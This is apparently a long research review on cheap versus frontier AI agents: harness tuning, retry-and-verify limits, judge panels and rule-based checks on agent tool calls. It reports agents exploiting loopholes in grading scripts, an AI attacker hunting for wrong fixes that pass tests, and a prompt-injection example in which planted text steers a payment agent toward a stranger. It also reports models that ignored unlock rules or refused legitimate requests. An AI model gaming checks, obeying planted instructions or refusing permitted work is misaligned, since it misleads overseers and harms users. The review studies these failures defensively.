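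Adaptation worked best on repetitive tasks. To measure variety, the researchers recorded the sequence of tools that frontier-model agents used in each case and counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Ranking the seven tasks by variety almost exactly reversed their ranking by score in the adapted harness (a rank correlation of −0.96). Because the seven tasks differ in many other ways, the researchers also made easier and harder mixtures of two of them, attendance auditing and budget approval, by changing how many distinct workflows each contained. Accuracy fell from 89.1% with the least variety to 68.0% with the most. A fixed plan helps only if the next case follows it, and in code refactoring every repository has a different layout and every request is for a different change.

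The model also has to be good enough to do whatever work remains. Gemma gained 48.8 points on average and Ministral only 15.5. Ministral scored zero on stock alerts and anomaly detection both before and after adaptation. It reached only 22.3% on writing browser tests, which requires reading a web page's code and writing new code however good the instructions are. But it rose from 0.2% to 63.3% on attendance auditing, so even a very weak model may be usable for a narrow job, though somebody would still need to check its work at that score.

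The comparison with Gemini favors the small models because each got a harness designed around its own failures, while Gemini stayed in the plain one. Gemini scored 85.7% on browser tests, where two adapted small models scored above 93%, so the plain harness probably contributed to some of its failures. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a company can replace its existing system than of how the models would compare after equal engineering. The choice of website tasks that a frontier model could already solve has the opposite effect, favoring Gemini.

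### When the gains do not carry over

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, got a much less encouraging result from a similar automatic search. They divided the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score on the final test was 63.2% with both the original harness and the evolved one. The cheapest model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 1.4 points lower with the evolved harness. On the search tasks, using the same budget for repeated attempts worked better than using it to improve the harness.

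The two studies are compatible if the variety of tasks matters as much as Yang and colleagues say. Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common beyond the command line, so lessons from one rarely apply to another. Wang and colleagues add that a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve. But they found large gains when they let the agent adapt its harness to a single unfamiliar game while playing it. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where the player must discover the rules, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. A game gives the agent detailed feedback and many chances to reuse what it has learned.

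Adding features to a general-purpose harness is no substitute for adapting it to the model's failures. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, on 50 tasks with the model held fixed. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a statistically significant increase in tasks solved, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a small improvement. Every change that the researchers linked to a drop in quality had passed the project's automated checks. A deployer who has tuned a cheap model to one version of a harness should therefore turn off automatic updates and repeat the tests before moving to another version.

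### Testing whether the rules themselves help

An adapted harness interrupts the agent more often than a plain one, and any interruption might help by making the agent look at its work again. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate this effect from that of the adaptation itself. The experiment used 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench and three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol, from cheapest to most expensive).

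They based their rules on failed runs. In one typical failure, the agent builds a working server, confirms that it responds and declares the task finished. The server then shuts down along with the agent's session, and the grader finds nothing running. The rule against this applies only if the task description asks for a service that stays available. If the agent tries to stop before it has both started the server in a separate session and tested it from a later command, the harness tells it to do both but leaves the work on the server to the agent.

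Terra's final set had 11 rules and came after 13 earlier configurations. Most of the rules add an instruction, and two block an action. Agarwal and Jain dropped several broad rules, such as a general requirement for deeper verification, because tasks tended to break when those rules took effect.

For the main experiment they took the 14 tasks to which Terra's rules applied, plus 16 to which none did, and ran each task twice under five conditions. One condition was a sham, which interrupted the agent at the same moments but with generic advice to review its work. On the 14 tasks the results were:

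| Condition | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Real rules | 60.7% |
| No rules | 39.3% |
| Sham interruption | 35.7% |
| Instruction to verify on every task | 39.3% |
| Request to reconsider the solution | 42.9% |

The real rules beat the sham by 25 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.1 to 46.4, and a second test falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.061). The records of what the agents did are more convincing. Agents behaved as the rule intended in 22 of 24 attempts with the real rules, and in at most 14 of 24 under any other condition. However, only 12 of those 22 attempts passed. In one task, the agent had to recreate a program. It compared its version with the original, as the rule required, but could not write one that matched.

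All 14 tasks came from the pool that Agarwal and Jain had used to develop the rules. The experiment is good evidence that a rule's wording matters on failures already seen, but it gives little reason to expect the same gain on new tasks, especially given Wang and colleagues' result on the same benchmark.

Agarwal and Jain also report that Terra with rules passed 71.4% of attempts on these 14 tasks, while Sol without rules passed 64.3% at twice the cost ($14.48 against $7.19). The interval for that difference runs from 21.4 points in Sol's favour to 35.7 in Terra's. The 71.4% comes from a separate run of the full benchmark. In the controlled experiment, Terra passed 60.7% with the same rules, slightly below Sol's score. It seems fair to call the two models about level on tasks chosen to suit Terra's rules. Agarwal and Jain cofounded Failproof AI, which sells the kind of infrastructure they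 tested. They published the rules and the result of every attempt, so others can check the figures, but they did not record how many hours the rules took to write.

### Harnesses that serve many models

*Forge* (Zambelli, 2026) takes a more general approach, adding the same protections to any small model. The software asks the model again after a malformed tool call, enforces required steps, handles errors and shortens the conversation when memory runs low. Zambelli announced that this raised the completion rate of an 8B model (one with eight billion weights) on multi-step tasks from about 53% to about 99%. The test ran nine scenarios 50 times each. Frontier models without the protections completed between 49% and 87%.

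Zambelli wrote both the scenarios and the protections, so the test probably favours the protections. Without Forge, every model, from tiny to frontier, scored 0% on recovering from errors, probably because the plain setup gave them no way to recover. On a later, harder suite of 26 scenarios, the 8B model went from single digits to 84% with Forge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 85% to 98%, according to the project's own page, *forge*. The small model had nearly tied with the frontier on the earlier test, but was 14 points behind on this one. The Forge tests also found that the same weights scored 0% with one program for running models and 78% with another, so the program is an easy thing to check before blaming a model.

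*SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a skill, a document that explains how to do one kind of task. The software turns the document into a list of steps and adds tips and warnings taken from successful and failed runs. The agent gets each tip when it reaches the relevant step. If it tries something associated with an earlier failure, the software blocks the action once and gives the reason, but allows it if the agent tries again. A block the agent can override is reasonable when the advice behind it may be wrong, but it would be useless as protection against harmful actions.

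On new versions of tasks for 15 skills, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 57.2% to 74.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.1% to 81.1%. Token use rose by an average of 8.7% across all the models tested. Most of the improvement came from the content of the guidance. Haiku reached 69.3% with all of it in the opening prompt, and delivering it step by step added the rest. The study covers only skills that all four models tested had managed at least once in five tries, so its results don't cover tasks beyond the weaker model's ability.

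The software company Writer compared its old harness with its new one on 22 office tasks and six models. *The Harness Effect* (Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new harness cut tokens per task by 38% on average and cut cost by 33% to 61%, depending on the model. The old harness resent about 49 kilobytes of instructions at every step. The new one condenses old conversation and keeps bulky results in files. The token count is a safer guide to the saving than the dollar figures, which look too high. They put 14,200 tokens at 21 cents, or about $15 per million, almost twice what Anthropic charges for input to Claude Fable 5.2.

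Average quality barely changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 78.5% to 85.8% while Qwen 3.6 fell from 71.0% to 67.9%. All seven clear declines in particular skills occurred in the three weaker models, mostly in work with external tools and in multi-step workflows. The new harness also lets a model delegate work to other agents, which Sonnet did successfully 85% of the time and Qwen 42%. The researchers, who work for Writer, treat the quality results as tentative. They ran the old harness only once and used other language models as judges.

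### Whether the gap between models narrows

These experiments let readers compare a weaker and a stronger model before and after a change of harness. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tool-use scenarios | 8B model, under 10 → 84 | Sonnet 4.6, 85 → 98 | over 75 | 14 |
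| 14 terminal tasks covered by Terra's rules | Terra, 35.7 → 71.4 | Sol, 64.3 → 85.7 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| 87 terminal tasks, success in both attempts | Terra, 55.2 → 60.9 | Sol, 64.4 → 73.6 | 9.2 | 12.7 |
| 15 skills | Haiku 4.5, 57.2 → 74.1 | Opus 4.6, 66.1 → 81.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Writer's office tasks | Qwen 3.6, 71.0 → 67.9 | Sonnet 4.6, 78.5 → 85.8 | 7.5 | 17.9 |
| 34 unseen terminal tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, 54.4 → 53.0 | GPT-5.4, 72.1 → 72.1 | 17.7 | 19.1 |

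A new harness usually helps strong models too. The gap between them and weaker models narrows most where the weaker model was failing for mechanical reasons or where the rules targeted its known failures. It widens where the new harness requires more of the model. Writer gave every model the same harness and assumed that each could use its features, while Yang and colleagues removed whatever a particular model could not handle.

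*Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that, for coding agents, more elaborate harnesses generally helped weaker models more, but the pattern was uneven, and some models may be too weak to use a complex harness at all. That would fit both Ministral's small gains and Qwen 3.6's decline. A deployer with a weak model should probably begin by removing tools and choices, and add features only if tests show that the model can use them.

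Whether the gap matters depends on whether a company would write guidance for Opus. If it never would, it can reasonably compare Haiku with guidance to Opus without it, and Haiku did better. If it would write guidance for either model, it should compare the two improved systems and use their failure rates to calculate the break-even loss. Improving the frontier system can be expensive, however. Sol's rules were broader than Terra's and took effect on 81 of the 87 tasks, which raised its total cost by 47.7%. Terra's rules raised its cost by 0.9%.

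### Redoing the work for the next model

Some repairs suit only one model. In Yang and colleagues' study, Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tools, and Qwen3-Coder sometimes wrote tool calls in XML when the harness required JSON. For the browser-testing task, Gemma's adapted harness supplied missing facts and required a successful test run, whereas Ministral's contained new tools for editing files. A company that switched between these two models and kept the same harness would have repairs for the old model's problems but not for the new one's.

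Repairs that describe the task or its environment last longer. When Lu and colleagues gave a model guidance developed with another model in the same agent program, it reached 94.2% of the success rate it achieved with its own guidance. Lewis's method of shortening old results also helped three other models without retuning. Because servers stop for the same reason whichever model started them, the rule about keeping them running worked for both of the other GPT-5.6 models, raising Sol from 7 to 19 successes in 21 attempts and Luna from 11 to 19.

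A harness can nevertheless help one model and hurt another in ways that are hard to predict from its design. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode does not continue a response that has hit the length limit. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other harnesses.

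It therefore makes sense to run a new model in the existing harness first and search for repairs only where it fails. This is easier if developers have kept workarounds for the old model separate from facts about the task, because they can then switch off the workarounds one at a time and see whether anything breaks. If a full search is needed, it costs $60 per task, which will usually be less than paying an engineer to read the failed runs and check the results.

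## Checking answers and trying again

Adapting the harness rarely removes every failure, but a cheap model can often succeed if it retries a task it has just failed, as Qwen3.8-27B could in Li and colleagues' tests of business agents. If an organisation had a way to recognise successful attempts, it could run the model several times and keep a good answer.

This works only if at least one attempt is correct and the verifier then picks a correct one. More attempts always make the first more likely, but they help much less with the second. On hard tasks, they mostly add wrong answers that the verifier might accept.

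### The case for many cheap attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that a model fixes by editing the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 for the whole set. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% and cost $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51.

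These figures apply only with a perfect verifier, because the tests that picked out the working fixes also grade the benchmark. A developer with a newly reported bug seldom has such tests. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues had to choose answers in other ways, such as taking the most common answer or the one a scoring model rated highest. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%, but raised the accuracy of the best selection method only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

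Selection has improved since then, but a gap remains. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the runs on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2 and found a correct run for 98.9% of the tasks. Their selection method scored 86.5% on that benchmark. With an ordinary model judge, which gives each run a whole-number score, 27% of comparisons between runs ended in a tie. Kwok and colleagues' method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

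In one example, two agents had each sped up a slow database query. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the other never checked its version against the real database. The judge's reasoning mentioned this difference, but in hedged terms that can easily be lost when the score is rounded to a whole number. Even with the finer scores, the judge rated a correct run above a failed one only about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

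### The precision ceiling

For a single task, let *p* be the chance that one attempt is correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability *a*, its true acceptance rate, and a wrong answer with probability *f*, its false acceptance rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $ap$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. If the system keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, and then submits it, the chance that the submitted answer is correct is

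$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one answer, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct, a limit called the precision ceiling.

Suppose a cheap model is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 20% of wrong answers, retrying can raise accuracy to at most 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.08), or about 88%. If it accepts only 5% of wrong answers, the limit is about 97%. To reach 90% accuracy, the verifier can accept at most about 16% of wrong answers.

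The system gets close to its ceiling quickly. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, it submits a correct answer 57% of the time when allowed one attempt, 84% when allowed up to three and 87% when allowed up to five. One checked attempt does slightly worse than an unchecked one because the verifier rejects a few correct answers. Coverage after five attempts is 99%, so nearly all the remaining failures are wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

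The ratio of correct to wrong answers shows more directly what the verifier contributes:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{f}$$

The cheap model gives 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one, and the verifier multiplies this by 4.75, to about 7.1. That beats an unchecked frontier model that is right 85% of the time, which gives about 5.7. With the same verifier, though, the frontier model would reach 96%, compared with 88% for the cheap one. The verifier therefore narrows the gap between the models from 25 points to about 9, which may be small enough to justify using the cheap one. If the cheap system saves 50 cents a task, it comes out ahead when a wrong answer costs less than about $5.70.

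Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. If the cheap model is right 95% of the time on half its tasks and 25% of the time on the other half, its average is still 60%. With the 20% verifier, the ceilings for the two halves are 99% and 61%, which average 80% instead of 88%. The easy tasks mostly pass at the first attempt, so most retries go to hard ones. In this example, 12% of the answers accepted at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 29% of those accepted at the second.

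### False passes from weaker models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument against the hope that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises in which each exercise comes with a few tests. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to check which accepted programs were correct.

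One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A small model called CodeGen-6B wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Such false passes made up a larger share of the accepted programs for weaker models. For several models the share was so large that, even with unlimited attempts, they would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with one unchecked attempt. Stroebl and colleagues trace much of the effect to exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises they analysed, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. A team with poor tests might gain more from improving the worst of them than from any number of extra attempts.

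They then gave each correct program a value of 1, set a penalty for each false pass, and treated attempts as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, so the model should not have tried at all. The example with easy and hard tasks shows why the limit is so low. In that example, a first attempt is worth making if the penalty for a false pass is less than about 7 times the value of a correct answer, but a second is worth making only if the penalty is less than about 2.4 times that value.

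The best limit was higher for the Code Llama and Command models when penalties were low. Their false passes increased slowly with the number of attempts, so many attempts were worth making. The exercises are also short, and all the models are old. There is still a ceiling whenever the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Other research seems to favour weak models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to judge the solutions, and found that weak models' errors are easier to detect. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models shrank by 75.7%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same pattern with HumanEval's tests, which accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

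This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because a weak model gives far more wrong answers, even though each one is less likely to pass the tests. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%, and the tests accepted every correct program, 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's.

A deployer should therefore measure the false acceptance rate on the cheap model's own answers, and measure it again after changing the model. A rate measured on a frontier model's answers will probably be an overestimate. This difference also helps the cheap model in the comparison above, which assumed that the verifier catches both models' mistakes equally well. But the difference would have to be very large to change the ranking, because the frontier model stays ahead until the verifier accepts about 76% of its wrong answers.

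### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Besides the number of attempts, a deployer has to choose which model to use, how many checks to run and how strict to make them. Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT that bases these choices on a pilot. The deployer runs each candidate model on a sample of tasks, usually 32 times per task, marks every answer right or wrong, and records the verifier's decision. From this, SPLIT estimates how much the tasks vary in difficulty, how often the verifier errs, and how often different models or repeated checks make the same mistakes. It then predicts the success rate of each combination that fits the budget and picks the best.

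Iyengar tested SPLIT on published data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software repair, covering 26 models. The planning tests used half the tasks as the pilot and the other half as the test. SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always choosing the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, where the verifier was simulated. The smallest budgets were too small for a single answer from Llama-3-70B but enough for three from Llama-3-8B. With large budgets, always choosing the strongest model was close to optimal.

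Strict checking can reduce the number of correct answers when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of software issues, an agent with one attempt fixed 32.5% of them. When a model judge rejected every fix it scored below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct. SPLIT chose no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two attempts, and a stricter check for four or more. These choices assume that a missing answer is no better than a wrong one. A company that loses more from a bad fix than from no fix should use a stricter check.

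A nearly optimal division of the budget can still give poor results if the models are weak at the task. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, SPLIT's plan solved only 15.3% of the test problems at the largest budget, and even the best plan in hindsight solved only 16.5%. The method also needs labelled answers from tasks that resemble the later work.

The same data show how much correlated failures reduce the value of trying again. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second cheap model helps less than it would if the models failed independently, since the two tend to get stuck on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B produced a gain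 of 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points calculated by assuming independent failures.

A deployer should therefore stop at the first accepted answer, and also after several rejections in a row. Stopping at the first accepted answer gave the same success rate as using the whole budget, and saved between 5% and 25% of it. After several rejections in a row, the model probably cannot do the task, and another attempt mainly adds another chance that the verifier will accept a wrong answer. Escalating the task is then more useful than trying again.

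### When more judges lower precision

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority verdict, which works well if the judges make different mistakes. But Iyengar found that of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges.

Majority voting lowered the precision ceiling. A single judge, picked at random from the eight, accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority of nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. Acceptance rose by a factor of 1.026 for correct answers and 1.052 for wrong ones, so the ratio $a/f$ fell slightly. In general, extra judges lower the ceiling whenever they increase false acceptance by a larger factor than true acceptance.

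Iyengar gives an artificial example in which the harm is larger. In it, 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough to pass three-quarters of the judge calls, and the other 40% pass only one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over a large number of calls accepts all the plausible ones and none of the rest, so it accepts 60%. If the calls always agree with each other on each correct answer, and accept nine in ten of these answers, extra calls don't change the true acceptance rate. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%.

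On real MATH-500 answers, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but changed measured success by no more than 0.3 points, so the main loss was the money spent on the calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%, and added 4.8 points of success when the model had 64 attempts. This difference seems hard to predict without a pilot.

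Judges from different companies are less independent than their names suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth about

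$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. Choosing judges from different families hardly helped, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The full panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to judging an agent's work. A panel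 does beat its average member, so it is a reasonable hedge for a deployer who doesn't know which judge is best. With a few hundred labelled answers, the deployer can identify the best judge and pay for that one alone.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *FUSE* (2026) points out that averaging a judge's repeated verdicts makes the judge steadier but leaves its balanced accuracy the same. Repetition can still help somewhat when the judge compares two answers, since noise matters more when the scores are close. Kwok and colleagues raised accuracy in such comparisons from 74.7% to 77.4% by using 16 evaluations instead of one. Asking the worker model to check itself is no substitute either, at least when the instruction is generic. In Agarwal and Jain's experiment, such an instruction left Terra's score unchanged.

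### What each kind of verifier can promise

A deployer who can choose should prefer verifiers whose acceptance proves the most. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

| Verifier | What acceptance shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement may not mean what the user intended |
| Executable tests | The program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | Anything on inputs that the tests leave out |
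| Database check | The final records meet the written conditions | Conditions nobody wrote down; harm along the way |
| Model judge | Another model found the answer convincing | Anything that looks convincing |

Most of the evidence on how often verifiers fail comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. It examines verifiers that grade answers during training, when the model can learn to exploit any weakness. A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't learn this way, but a system that retries until an answer passes will also find weaknesses by chance.

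A proof checker such as Lean is among the most reliable kinds of software, but somebody has to translate the problem into formal language first, and few office tasks have a formal statement. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. One system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then proved them reached a precision of only 84.5%.

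Tests are more widely available, but their quality varies widely. One study set an AI attacker to look for wrong fixes that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled issues on the first try and for 28.5% after repeated tries. A cheap model would not be searching for wrong fixes, so its rate of false passes should be lower, but the increase shows that repeated tries can let more wrong fixes through. Having a language model write better tests doesn't easily solve this, because 61.9% of such tests in the same study were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

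For agents that change records, the closest equivalent is to inspect the records afterwards. The budget agent's harness can add up the approved items again and compare each total with the department's limit. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that has read-only access to the files and web pages an agent has worked on, so it can repeat its inspection without changing them. Unless the agent's own attempts run on a copy of the records, a retry starts from whatever the failed attempt left behind.

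Scripts that inspect an agent's work can have loopholes too. In tests of 13 frontier models, agents exploited them in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. Tightening the scripts cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed, so doing this is probably worth an engineer's time.

Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. One judge in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong MATH-500 answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With a worker that is right 60% of the time, those rates limit accuracy to at most 79%. Some judges are also very easy to fool. Llama-3-70B accepted non-answers, such as a single punctuation mark or an empty phrase that sounds like the start of some reasoning, 80.6% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 6.0%, but Gupta and Joshi note that larger judges are not reliably safer.

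A few judges err towards rejecting correct answers, which suits cheap models. The scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With the same worker, it would raise the ceiling to about 98%, and the system would need 2.7 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.6. The extra attempts are well worth it when each costs a few cents. The 2.0% is probably too low, though, because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Retrying also fails if the judge rejects every correct answer to a question.

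For much office work, a model judge is the only automatic verifier available. Ordinary code cannot determine whether a summary left out the point that mattered, whether a reply to an angry customer strikes the right tone, or which of two contradictory notices governs a payment. The same is true of research reports, legal memos and most advice. Code can still check parts of these tasks, such as whether every figure in a summary appears in the source document or whether a reply offers a refund above the limit. The rest needs either a human reviewer or a model judge whose false acceptance rate has been measured on a labelled sample.

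## Limiting what the agent is allowed to do

An action that is hard to undo, such as sending money, has to be checked before the agent takes it, because rejecting the finished answer does not undo it. Policy enforcement does this by comparing each proposed call with a set of rules, called the policy, before the harness runs it.

### A refund, step by step

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system that a team mostly from Google published in October. In one example, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for this task only. The agent must first list the transactions. It may then make one payment, to someone who sent money in the past week and for an amount that appears in that week's transactions.

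Suppose the list shows $120 from Dana, and planted text in the description of another payment misleads the agent into proposing to send $1,200 to an account that is not on the list. The harness passes this proposal to the enforcement code before running it. The agent has listed the transactions, as required, but the recipient is not among the senders, so the code blocks the call and reports to the agent which argument failed which condition. The agent tries again with Dana's account and $120, and the payment goes through. The code then blocks any further payment.

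A simpler policy is a list of permitted tools. For this request, the list would have to include the payment tool, so the agent could also send $1,200 to a stranger. The policy cannot fix the recipient and amount in advance either, because nobody knows them until the agent has read the transactions. The policy has to depend on what the agent has already done and seen.

Retrying after a denial works best when there is another way to do the job. On long tasks, Sapien's agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On short tasks, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 denials, usually because the policy was wrong about the one action the task needed. In one case, the policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the name in the database was "London Luxury".

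### A guarantee that holds for any model

Operating systems have long let untrusted programs request actions while a small piece of trusted code grants or refuses them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) applies this design to agents. Only permitted calls can run, no matter what the model proposes or why. Safety then depends on whether the rules are right and the code applies them correctly, and people can examine both before the agent goes live.

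According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a check on an agent's actions works only if every action that matters passes through it and the facts it relies on are accurate. If the agent can open a network connection directly, a rule on its email tool will not stop data from leaving through that connection.

Putting the same rules in the model's instructions does not guarantee that the model will follow them. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes a test in which agents were allowed to operate a lock only if seven conditions held. With all seven in its instructions, Mistral Small 24B still opened the lock wrongly in 106 of 120 episodes. In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlockings across all the models, the model had looked up the fact that should have stopped it. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem and completed only 17 of 60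 legitimate requests. Using a second model as the checker lowered the average rate of wrongful unlocking from 25% to 18%, which is still far too high for a lock.

### Testing the rules against a hijacked agent

The usual security test plants instructions in an agent's data and counts how often the attack works. The result depends on both the strength of the rules and the model's resistance to planted instructions. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controls the agent, and asked whether the rules allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker can fool any language model that checks untrusted text during the task.

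The policies were tested on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, which were paired with attackers' goals to make 949 attack cases. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools, and 212 attack cases were written for it. Because of the expense, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran on the full Toolathlon set, and the other models ran on 20 tasks with 40 attack cases. The table shows the share of attack cases that each kind of policy blocked.

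| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon subset, tool list | Toolathlon subset, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien blocked 64.6% of cases and tool lists blocked 32.4%. Tool lists score much better on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. The Toolathlon attacks use the same tools and data as the task, as a competent attacker would, so they are probably a better test of how much protection a tool list gives.

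Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as they did without a policy. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks. On the Toolathlon subset, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. On the full set, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

The larger drawback is delay. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without, and an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without. Most of the delay came from writing the policy, which took 148 seconds per Toolathlon task, while the rule checks took less than a millisecond per step. The policy also gave agents a plan to follow, so they needed about 20% fewer model calls with Sapien on the Toolathlon tasks they completed both with and without it.

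### When the model writes its own rules

In every Sapien run, the model that did the work also wrote the policy, so a company that switches to a cheaper model would be switching the model that writes its rules too. This hardly matters on AgentDojo for the models tested, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 are only 1.4 points apart, but on the Toolathlon subset they are 17.5 points apart. Long tasks leave more room for loose rules, such as one that names the folder an agent may write to but not the file.

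That gap is only seven cases out of 40, so some of it may be chance. Ability does not explain the whole ranking, because Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on AgentDojo and the worst on the Toolathlon subset. The experiment included no small open models.

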